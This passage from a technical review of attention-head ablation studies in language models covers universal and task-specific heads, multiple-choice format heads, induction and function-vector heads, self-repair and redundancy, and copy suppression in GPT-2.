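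Ablating L1H31 does equal damage on GSM8K but leaves MMLU intact, so "universal" is a matter of degree. The head's selectivity score for GSM8K depends on which other tests are in the table. If MMLU were the only other test, the score would be 77.0 points, and L1H31 would look like an almost perfect mathematics head. Adding HumanEval reduces the score to 8.9 points.

Even L1H29 has almost no effect on swearing or rhyming. Those are the two tests that Bair and colleagues wrote themselves, so the cause may be the form of the prompts rather than the abilities tested.

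Heads in the other models vary in the same way. Removing L1H23 from Llama 3.2 3B lowers its score by 64.4 points on GSM8K and 35.6 on MMLU, much like removing L1H29 from the 8B model. Removing L0H27 from Qwen2.5 14B lowers its score by 44.5 points on code and 19.7 on mathematics but only 1.9 on the general benchmarks, so this head is closer to one for code and mathematics than to a universal one. All the universal heads in the study are in the first two layers.

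These figures come from zero ablation, so the heads still need to be tested with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which removes heads from reasoning models, treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely removed.

### Broken output and lost ability

Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. It answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. On HumanEval it printed a string of backticks, and on multiple-choice questions it gave every option an extremely low likelihood.

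A model that had lost only its mathematical ability would still write readable solutions, but with wrong numbers in them. Accuracy can't distinguish this failure from one where the model outputs a string of backticks, because both outputs count as wrong.

Suppose an intact model answers 80 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. Without head P, it gives 95 readable answers, of which 30 are correct. Without head Q, it gives only 10 readable answers, of which 8 are correct. Removing Q lowers accuracy more, but mostly because it stops the model from giving readable answers. Among the readable answers, 80% are correct without Q and only 32% without P, so removing P damaged the mathematics. The 10 questions that got readable answers without Q may have been easy, so the researcher should also check how the intact model did on them.

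A score far below chance is another warning sign. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on abstract patterns, such as working out that B comes after AAABAAA. The questions had four options, and the intact model answered 71.5% correctly. The researchers then removed heads in order of how much each helped the model reach the right answer, starting with the most helpful. Accuracy was below 25% with 125 of the 5,120 heads removed and zero with 800 removed. A model that had lost only the ability to work out the patterns should still get about a quarter right by guessing, so a score of zero probably means that it had stopped choosing among the four options.

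### Multiple-choice heads in smaller models

A head can also matter for the format of a question and not for its subject. Bair and colleagues found such heads with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These are the points lost when they removed each head alone:

| Test | L0H14, Llama 3.2 3B | L0H16, Llama 3.2 3B | L0H22, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
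| MMLU | 36.7 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| WMDP biology | 41.1 | 40.1 | 30.5 |
| WMDP chemistry | 20.3 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 15.1 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| BoolQ | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

Removing either L0H14 or L0H16 reduces all four knowledge tests to roughly the level of guessing.

The score on ARC-Challenge doesn't fall, even though it also requires scientific knowledge, so the drops on MMLU and WMDP don't show that these heads store knowledge. The difference may come from the format. In the usual versions of MMLU and WMDP, the model sees four options and answers with a letter, while ARC-Challenge is scored by comparing the likelihood of the full text of each answer. Bair and colleagues also think the heads may serve the format, though they call them "knowledge-based multiple choice" heads.

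The results for L1H31 in the larger model fit this explanation. Removing it leaves scores on MMLU and all three parts of WMDP almost unchanged but reduces ARC-Challenge to chance, the reverse of what happens with L0H14. A table with MMLU as its only knowledge benchmark would therefore mislead readers about both heads.

Bair and colleagues found no head of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B and had little success localising hazardous knowledge there. In the run they report in detail, removing five heads chosen for each subject lowered scores by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity.

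### A screen of three models

Quirke chose heads by their selectivity in three instruction-following models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The screen used 25 short prompts for each kind of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or prime), dates, clock times and, as a control, factual recall. Quirke set heads to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, in nats.

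This gave 18 pairs of a model and a family, with a set of five heads for each. Quirke judged 13 of the sets cleanly selective. Two more damaged their target but also did considerable harm elsewhere, and three were not selective. Some examples:

| Model and family | Damage to target | Largest other damage | Selectivity | Quirke's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | Clean |
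| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.364 | 0.051 | 0.313 | Clean |
| Llama, digits | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 | Clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | Clean |
| Mistral, digits | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | Broad |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | Not selective |

Most of these effects are moderate. A loss of 0.364 nats leaves the right answer with about 70% of its former probability, while a loss of 1.875 nats leaves it with 15%. The count of 13 also depends on how one separates clean effects from broad ones. Quirke counts Llama's dates as clean, although the largest damage to another family is 60% of the damage to the target, but counts Mistral's digits as broad, where the same figure is only 44%.

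Some sets depend mainly on one head. In Qwen's arithmetic set, removing L23H12 alone worsens performance by 0.258 nats, while removing any other head worsens it by at most 0.049. The effects in Llama's digits set are more even, ranging from 0.095 to 0.177 nats across its five heads. Mistral's arithmetic set fails because of a single head, L0H29. Removing it worsens performance on arithmetic by 0.877 nats, but its selectivity is only 0.001, meaning that it does almost exactly as much damage to another family.

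Quirke compared some of the selected sets of heads with random sets, and ablating the selected heads did unusually large damage in every case. The damage was most concentrated for digits, arithmetic and clock times in Qwen, while in several Llama and Mistral sets it was spread across many heads that each had a mild effect.

A later test that used exact answers gave weaker evidence that L23H12 is specific to arithmetic. Removing it turned 9.2% of answers from right to wrong on 120 arithmetic prompts, but the figure was 10.0% in the worst-affected other family, mostly from clock times. Removing the other four heads in the set and keeping L23H12 did no damage, so L23H12 is the important head in the set, but this test doesn't support calling it an arithmetic head. Removing it doesn't seem to break the output, since plausible wrong answers became more likely when Quirke removed the whole set.

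Clock-time problems also require addition and subtraction, so a model may not process them separately from arithmetic. L16H21 and L15H13 are the two main mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, but Quirke's sets for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, list them under clock times and dates rather than arithmetic. Removing L15H13 raises the loss by 0.787 nats on dates and 0.723 on another task family, so its selectivity is only 0.064. Removing any one head in the arithmetic set raises the loss by at most 0.042 nats. If L16H21 and L15H13 do the same work in both models, the selectivity criterion excluded them from the arithmetic set because they help with several kinds of calculation.

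For the same reason, the method would tend to leave out shared heads, since a head that matters equally for two families gets a selectivity near zero in both. It is therefore unsurprising that no head appears in the sets for two families in the same model, though Quirke takes this as evidence against a simple account in which all the computation tasks share heads.

L0H25, the Qwen head on both of Bair and colleagues' lists, ranks first in Quirke's set for factual recall. Its figures there are hard to reconcile, because removing it alone gives a selectivity of 5.27 nats, while removing the whole set does only 0.40 nats of damage. It would be worth measuring the head again on every task family before labeling it.

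### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given a few English words with their French translations may translate the next word without further instructions. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of head that could be responsible for this, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

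One kind is the induction head, like the one that completes "Nadia Okafor". The other is the function-vector head, whose output carries information about which task the examples show. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They inserted that average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

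The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But function-vector heads usually ranked near the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were related. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads and make induction look more important than it was.

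Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt. At first, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads whenever they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

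The outcome depended on the measure. Olsson and colleagues had measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Both measures are called in-context learning, so a table of heads and tasks should give each its own column.

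These experiments don't settle whether the ability depends on one head or many. Even the smallest set, 1% of the heads, is about ten heads in Pythia 6.9B, and one of them could account for most of the effect. Pinier and colleagues' results suggest that the ability is spread more widely. Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, removing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing the same number of random heads, and this largest difference came when 12.5% of all heads were gone. Their task was to complete patterns after three solved examples, though, and they too removed heads cumulatively, so one of the first few heads could still be an outlier.

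Heads in the same group can also have opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples, and found that some heads supported the right answer while others suppressed it. In the smallest model, on one of the two rule tasks, zeroing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats. Zeroing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29 nats, and zeroing both groups barely changed it.

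Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points across the three models and two tasks. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4% on questions with two possible answers, so the model had been doing little better than guessing. In the same model, one group of heads suppressed the right answer on a rule task. When the model had to supply antonyms, the group and one head within it both supported the right answer. On country capitals, the group suppressed the right answer again, while that head had little effect.

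## When other heads make up for the missing one

A head can contribute a lot to a task even when ablating it alone has almost no effect. Sometimes the cause is redundancy, where other heads already do the same work in the intact model and their contribution is enough. Another possible cause is self-repair, where later components change their output after the ablation and offset part of the loss.

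Suppose the best wrong answer to a question has a logit of 2. With redundancy, two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, so if a researcher removes one of them, the right answer still wins by 3 to 2. With self-repair, only one head adds 3, and a later head adds nothing until the researcher removes the first. The later head then starts to add 2.5, and the right answer wins by 2.5 to 2.

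Accuracy stays the same in both cases, but the logit of the right answer drops from 6 to 3 in the redundant model and only from 3 to 2.5 in the self-repairing one. A continuous score therefore reveals this kind of redundancy much better than self-repair. To tell the two apart, a researcher can save the other head's output from the intact run and hold it fixed during the ablation. The redundant model still answers correctly, but the self-repairing one fails because its logit for the right answer is 0.

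### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the total effect of removing it. The direct effect is the head's logit contribution, as defined earlier, but for the correct token alone. Let $c_j$ be the output of component $j$ at the final position, $w$ the vector for the correct token, and $S$ the factor by which the model's last normalisation step divides the residual stream. Apart from a constant, the logit is a sum over components, and the direct effect $D_h$ of head $h$ is one term of it:

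$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j w \cdot c_j, \qquad D_h = \frac{w \cdot o^h}{S}$$

Let $\Delta$ stand for the value after the ablation minus the value before it. Earlier components and the other heads of the same layer don't change, so the change in the logit has only three parts:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta D_h + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \Delta D_j + \text{(effect of the new } S)$$

Subtracting $\Delta D_h$ leaves what the rest of the model did in response:

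$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D_h$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and resample ablation reduces it to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components depended on the head and do worse without it.

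This is a net figure, so 0.4 of repair and 0.4 of breakage would cancel out. It is also not useful for heads that affect the output only through other heads. Their direct effect is zero, so any damage from removing them counts as breakage, even if other heads make up for most of the loss.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three "name-mover" heads copy the right name, Mary, to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others, which they called "backup name movers", did more of the copying.

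Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this again, using the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

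Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response supports the answer. The loss is only about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components compensated for the freezing. The backups also contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so this small group of heads shows both redundancy and self-repair.

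### Later layers that had been opposing the head

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer often compensated. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

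They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. This can look like self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The measured self-repair is then 0.7, although no other component took over the head's work.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of this compensation to individual MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, they looked at the tokens on which L30H8 had its largest direct effects. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Attention heads can also oppose earlier heads.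 In copy suppression, for example, a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier heads have made likely.

Some heads can provide backup while others weaken their opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The net response of the backup heads grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair in the name task comes from opposition already present in the intact model. This may be closer to the usual account than it sounds. If a later head contributes less whenever the name movers contribute more, it counteracts them in the intact model and acts as a backup when they are ablated, so the model needs no special mechanism for dealing with damage.

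### Self-repair on ordinary text

The sentences in the name task are all very similar, so Rushing and Nanda also tested ordinary text. They resample-ablated heads one at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. Because a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

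Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, while ablating early heads tended to cause breakage. The repair was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the prediction improved. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect on a token did not clearly predict how much the logit would change.

Rushing and Nanda even found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In this model, the attention and MLP parts of a layer take the same input, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head to compensate for it. The repair comes from layer normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by $S$. If $S'$ is the factor after the ablation and everything else stays fixed,

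$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D_h.$$

$S$ grows with the length of the residual vector. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest, so removing it shortens the vector and makes $S'$ smaller than $S$. This scales up the remaining contributions by $S/S'$. If the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

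The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, resample ablation reduced the scale factor on 91% of the selected tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers.

This kind of repair can't restore a lost answer, because the last normalisation step rescales every token's logit by the same factor, apart from constants, and so keeps the tokens in the same order. The rescaling can make the damage to the correct token's logit look smaller, but it can't improve accuracy when the model always picks the likeliest token.

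Normalisation also doesn't explain the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scale factors at their values from the intact model, about 80% of the increase in those heads' ablation effects remained.

The reason models compensate for a missing head is less clear. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer may improve a running prediction of the next token. If so, when one head fails to do its job, a later head that can do the same job would do it instead.

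### A small model with a spare for its strongest head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a character that matched one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model had to find the answer in the examples, a task that induction heads can do. The model reached 99.99% accuracy.

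Removing the strongest induction head, head 3 of the eight in the second layer, reduced performance by about 1 percentage point. Removing any other head in that layer made almost no difference. From these results alone, every head seems nearly dispensable.

Singh and colleagues then switched off all the second-layer heads except one. With only head 3 on, the model still scored 98%, about the same as with the other seven heads on and head 3 off. Several of the weaker heads also did well on their own, and heads with stronger induction patterns tended to do better.

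This is a clear case of redundancy, because removing one head can't change the output of others in its layer, and no further layer of heads or MLPs follows. The effect of removing head 3 therefore depends on its neighbours. If they were already off, removing it too would probably reduce accuracy to chance, which is 50% for the two labels in the example. The effect would then be at least about 48 points, compared with 1 point in the intact model.

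The spare heads may exist because they help during training. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active, it learned the task no matter which head they chose, but more slowly than with all eight.

### Induction heads in six larger models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang tested whether a few induction heads account for copying in larger models. Each input was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second.

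Wang picked the five heads in each model with the clearest induction patterns and mean-ablated them together. The study also ablated a larger "community" that contained most or all of the five, such as the set of 30 heads in GPT-2 described earlier. Wang had grouped these heads by the strength of the connections in their weights. The table gives the percentage of the gain that each ablation destroyed:

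| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
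| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The random sets are as large as the whole community, and each figure is the median of five draws. A value above 100% means the model predicted the copy worse than it did the original block.

The clearest evidence that other heads can do the copying comes from GPT-2-medium. Removing its five strongest induction heads barely affected the gain. Removing the community of 47 heads destroyed nearly all of it, while removing random sets of the same size did little harm.

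The controls are less reassuring for other models. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the community, so that result is weak evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers. To match it by layer, the random sets had to include 222 of the community's heads, which probably explains why removing them did so much damage. In GPT-2-large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the ablation damaged much more than copying.

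The low figures for the five heads in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large don't prove self-repair either, because these models may have more than five useful induction heads. Wang did not freeze the remaining heads, so the experiment can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

In GPT-2, head L4H11 attends to the previous token, and its weights connect it more strongly than any other head to the keys of all five induction heads. Removing L4H11 alone destroyed only 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 community heads outside the top five destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. Evidently, some of the 24 can supply what the induction heads need when L4H11 is missing.

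The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects, 60.8% and 72.9%, add up to more than the 94.7% from removing all 30. This makes sense if the two groups handle different steps of the same process, since breaking either step would stop most of the copying.

### Exposing the missing heads, and what it costs

Removing several heads at once is the most direct way to show that heads compensate for one another, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three.

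Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting with a head or set of heads that the researcher already suspects. They measure the effect of ablating each of the other heads, first with the suspected heads intact and then with them ablated too, and rank the other heads by how much the effect grows. For a single suspected head in Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 2,048 evaluations, half of which are already available from a full scan that uses the same score.

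The second scan is needed because a completely dormant backup head can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's activity, gradient and single-head effect in the intact model can always tell the two apart.

On the name task, the method ranked a known backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. Removing different heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was finding backups for these particular name movers. The results were weaker across twelve tests covering several mechanisms. The ranking agreed with measured self-repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

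Another approach builds up a set of heads to remove and then trims it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. The program ranks heads by their individual effects and removes them in that order until a classifier recognises the disorder in the model's writing. It then restores every head that didn't need to be removed, until restoring any one of those left in the set would undo the effect. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, writing task and type of aphasia. But other sets might have the same effect, and the initial ranking can place a dormant backup near the bottom.

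Removing a larger set of heads is also more likely to damage the model as a whole. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of StarCoder2, a family of programming models, by up to 13.6% on Java code by removing a few selected heads. Removing too many made performance collapse, so random controls matter for sets of heads too.

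Keeping only one head in a layer takes one evaluation per head, and it reveals heads whose work others can duplicate. But it shows what a head can do without the others in its layer, not how much the intact model relies on it. A head that needs a partner in the same layer will fail the test even if it is essential. In a large model with 32 heads per layer, switching off the other 31 may also disrupt the model so much that the result is useless.

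Direct effects take the least compute to measure, since a single intact run gives them for every head, and self-repair can't change them. But measuring them would also miss L4H11, because it works through the induction heads.

### Outlier heads and missing backups

A head can stand out in ablation because later components barely compensate for its loss, even if its direct effect is no larger than that of other heads in its layer. Suppose two heads in the same layer each have a direct effect of 2 on the logit of the right answer. Later components make up for 1.8 when the first head is removed, but only 0.1 when the second is. The effects measured by ablation are then 0.2 and 1.9, so the second head looks more than nine times as important although their direct effects are equal.

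Conversely, a head may contribute far more than its neighbours and have no backup because none of them does anything similar. The two main mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, L16H21 and L15H13, may fit this description, since neither seems able to replace the other.

Breakage may also explain some of the damage from ablating the universal heads in the first two layers. Removing L1H29 from the same model lowered its GSM8K score by 77 points, even though 30 later layers could have compensated. Ablating early heads tended to cause breakage in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, so part of this drop may occur because later layers no longer work properly on the altered residual stream.

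An outlier may stand out only because it has less backup than the other heads in its layer. To test this, a researcher can run a second scan for each of these neighbours to identify its likely backups, then hold them at their outputs from the intact model so that they can't compensate. If removing the neighbour now does as much damage as removing the outlier, the original gap came from the difference in backup. If the gap remains, the outlier probably contributes more than the neighbour. In Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 1,000 further evaluations per neighbour, or some 32,000 for the whole layer, so it is practical only for a few promising heads or with a score that doesn't require the model to generate text.

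## Finding out what an outlier head does

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but two heads whose removal does equal damage may do different things. One might fetch a number from the question, while the other adds a constant that the next layer depends on. To tell them apart, researchers look at where each head attends and what it writes. They also find the positions where its output matters, and try inserting that output into the model's run on another prompt.

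### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke, whose screen of three models appeared earlier, separates four kinds of evidence about a head:

| Evidence | Experiment | Meaning of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head | The model does worse on the task without it |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
| Repair | Remove the head, then restore its original output at some positions of the same prompt | The output matters at those positions |
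| Transfer | Insert the head's output from one prompt into another | The output carries something that still works in a new context |

A head can pass the first three tests and fail the last.

Quirke's classifier tests whether the kind of question can be decoded from a head's output. It averages the head's outputs for each kind of question and assigns a new output to the kind with the nearest average. For L28H19 in Llama 3 8B, it correctly classified questions as being about odd, even, prime or composite numbers 92% of the time. But later layers don't necessarily use all the information that a classifier can extract.

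In Llama 3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols in a pattern such as AAABAAA. The model's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads 100% of the time.

### Reading the attention pattern and the weights

The easiest way to start is to average a head's attention pattern over many prompts and see which tokens get the most weight. A striking pattern can mislead, though. Pinier and colleagues also describe "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that appears only once, like the B in AAABAAA. The pattern looks intelligent, and people solving the same puzzles shift their gaze in a similar way. But removing 800 of these heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually left it below 50%.

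The value and output matrices determine what a head writes. Let $m_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ after the first MLP, and $u_a$ the vector the model uses to calculate the logit of token $a$. If the head attends only to $t$, then apart from rescaling it changes the logit of $a$ by

$$u_a \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, m_t.$$

A researcher can calculate how attending to one token changes the logit of another, for every pair of tokens, without running the model on any text. The head copies if attending to a token mostly raises that token's own logit, and suppresses what it attends to if that logit mostly falls. A similar calculation with the query and key matrices shows which tokens attract the head's attention.

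Like the logit contribution, this works best for late heads that write directly to the model's prediction.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The fullest account of a single head from this early work is *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studies L10H7 in GPT-2 small. Earlier studies had noticed that a few heads, including this one, made the right answer less likely on narrow tasks. A scan on such a task gives L10H7 a negative effect, so the model seems better off without it. The paper explains why the head is useful on ordinary text.

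In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7's query at "and" reflects that prediction, so the head attends back to "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits fall most. McDougall and colleagues also used the vector for a predicted token as the query, and the strongest match was the same token's key in 95.7% of cases. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, the head could just be matching similar vectors. But it matched identical tokens much less reliably when the query was the token's input representation, so it responds to predictions and not simply to repeated words.

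They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Averages replaced everything else. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's using the KL divergence $D$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

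$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, averaged over a large sample of web text. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%. So most of the unexplained part comes from things the head writes besides lowering the attended token's logit. Copy suppression explained 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the prediction most.

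These percentages measure changes in probability, not how often the head suppresses copying. They also cover only the head's direct effect on the prediction, although this is most of the head's effect on loss. The explanation doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards.

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair described in the previous section. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, had less copying to suppress, so they lowered the right name's score less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

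### Restoring the output in the same prompt

A repair experiment starts with the head switched off everywhere, then puts its original output back at some positions. The recovery is the share of the damage that this undoes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage without the head} - \text{damage after restoration}}{\text{damage without the head}}$$

Restoring the output at every position always gives a recovery of 1, because it cancels the ablation. The experiment is informative only when the researcher restores some positions and not others. Quirke compares the positions of the prompt with those at which the model produces the answer:

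| Head | Model and questions | Recovery, prompt positions | Recovery, answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23H12 | Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| L0H5 | Llama 3 8B, digits | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| L0H0 | Qwen2.5 7B, clock times | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The model needs L23H12 while it produces the answer, and the other two while it processes the question. For L0H0, Quirke's detailed results attribute the 0.82 figure to the second half of the prompt, so the head's output at the beginning seems to matter little.

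Testing heads as a group can hide such differences. For Qwen's five clock-time heads together, restoring the prompt positions gave a recovery of 0.72, and restoring the answer positions gave 0.48. These add up to more than 1, so part of the damage can be undone at either set of positions.

Restoring a head's output brings back everything the head normally writes, including any constant part, so a high recovery doesn't show what the output contains. L0H0's output could indicate which operation later layers should perform, carry a number, or just keep the residual stream within its usual range.

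### Moving the output into another prompt

L0H0 was a promising candidate for a transfer test. It ranked first among the heads Quirke selected for clock times, and classifiers could extract task information from those heads. Restoring L0H0's output in the prompt also reversed most of the damage.

Suppose the source prompt is "What time is it 3 hours after 7:00?" and the target prompt is "What time is it 3 hours before 7:00?" The right answers are 10:00 and 4:00. If L0H0's output on the source prompt causes the model to add, inserting that output into the model's run on the target prompt should make 10:00 more likely.

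When Quirke moved L0H0's output from addition prompts to subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. This looks like a successful transfer.

A control experiment rules out the explanation that the head's output switched the model from subtraction to addition. Quirke moved the output between prompts that asked for the same operation but differed in other ways. The log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.338, which makes it about 3.8 times as likely, and a change of operation can't explain that rise. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the inserted output had a broad effect on the model.

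This is less surprising given that L0H0 is in the first layer, where heads receive only the tokens, before any other component has processed them. Its output is therefore a mixture of information about individual tokens in the source prompt, and can't include any earlier processing of the question's meaning.

In another of Quirke's controls, the source and target prompts require different operations but have the same answer, which catches heads that only make a particular answer more likely. In a further control, the target receives its own original output, which should change nothing. Quirke also required the model's top answer to change, since a small shift in probability may have no practical effect. In Qwen, for example, inserting part of the information from L14H15 raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.222 but didn't change the answer to any of ten close questions.

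### How much the failed transfers prove

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions, and all eight failed the transfer test. For example, restoring L0H5 in Llama repaired all the damage, but moving its output changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001.

Some of these failures were predictable, because there may be nothing to transfer if a head's output contains hardly any readable information about the operation. In Mistral 7B, the classifier used L8H1's output to identify which of five kinds of comparison a question asked for, and was right only 4% of the time, well below chance. For L25H12, which the model uses for dates, it was right 56% of the time, while guessing between "before" and "after" would be right about half the time.

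Testing the five digit heads in Llama 3 8B is more informative because they include L28H19, from which the classifier could identify the kind of question so well. Moving the five heads' outputs from the second half of the prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.16 and changed the top answer in 1.3% of cases. But L28H19 matters mainly at the answer positions, so even this test may have moved its output from the wrong positions.

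The full transfer test, with its controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task. All the prompts followed fixed templates.

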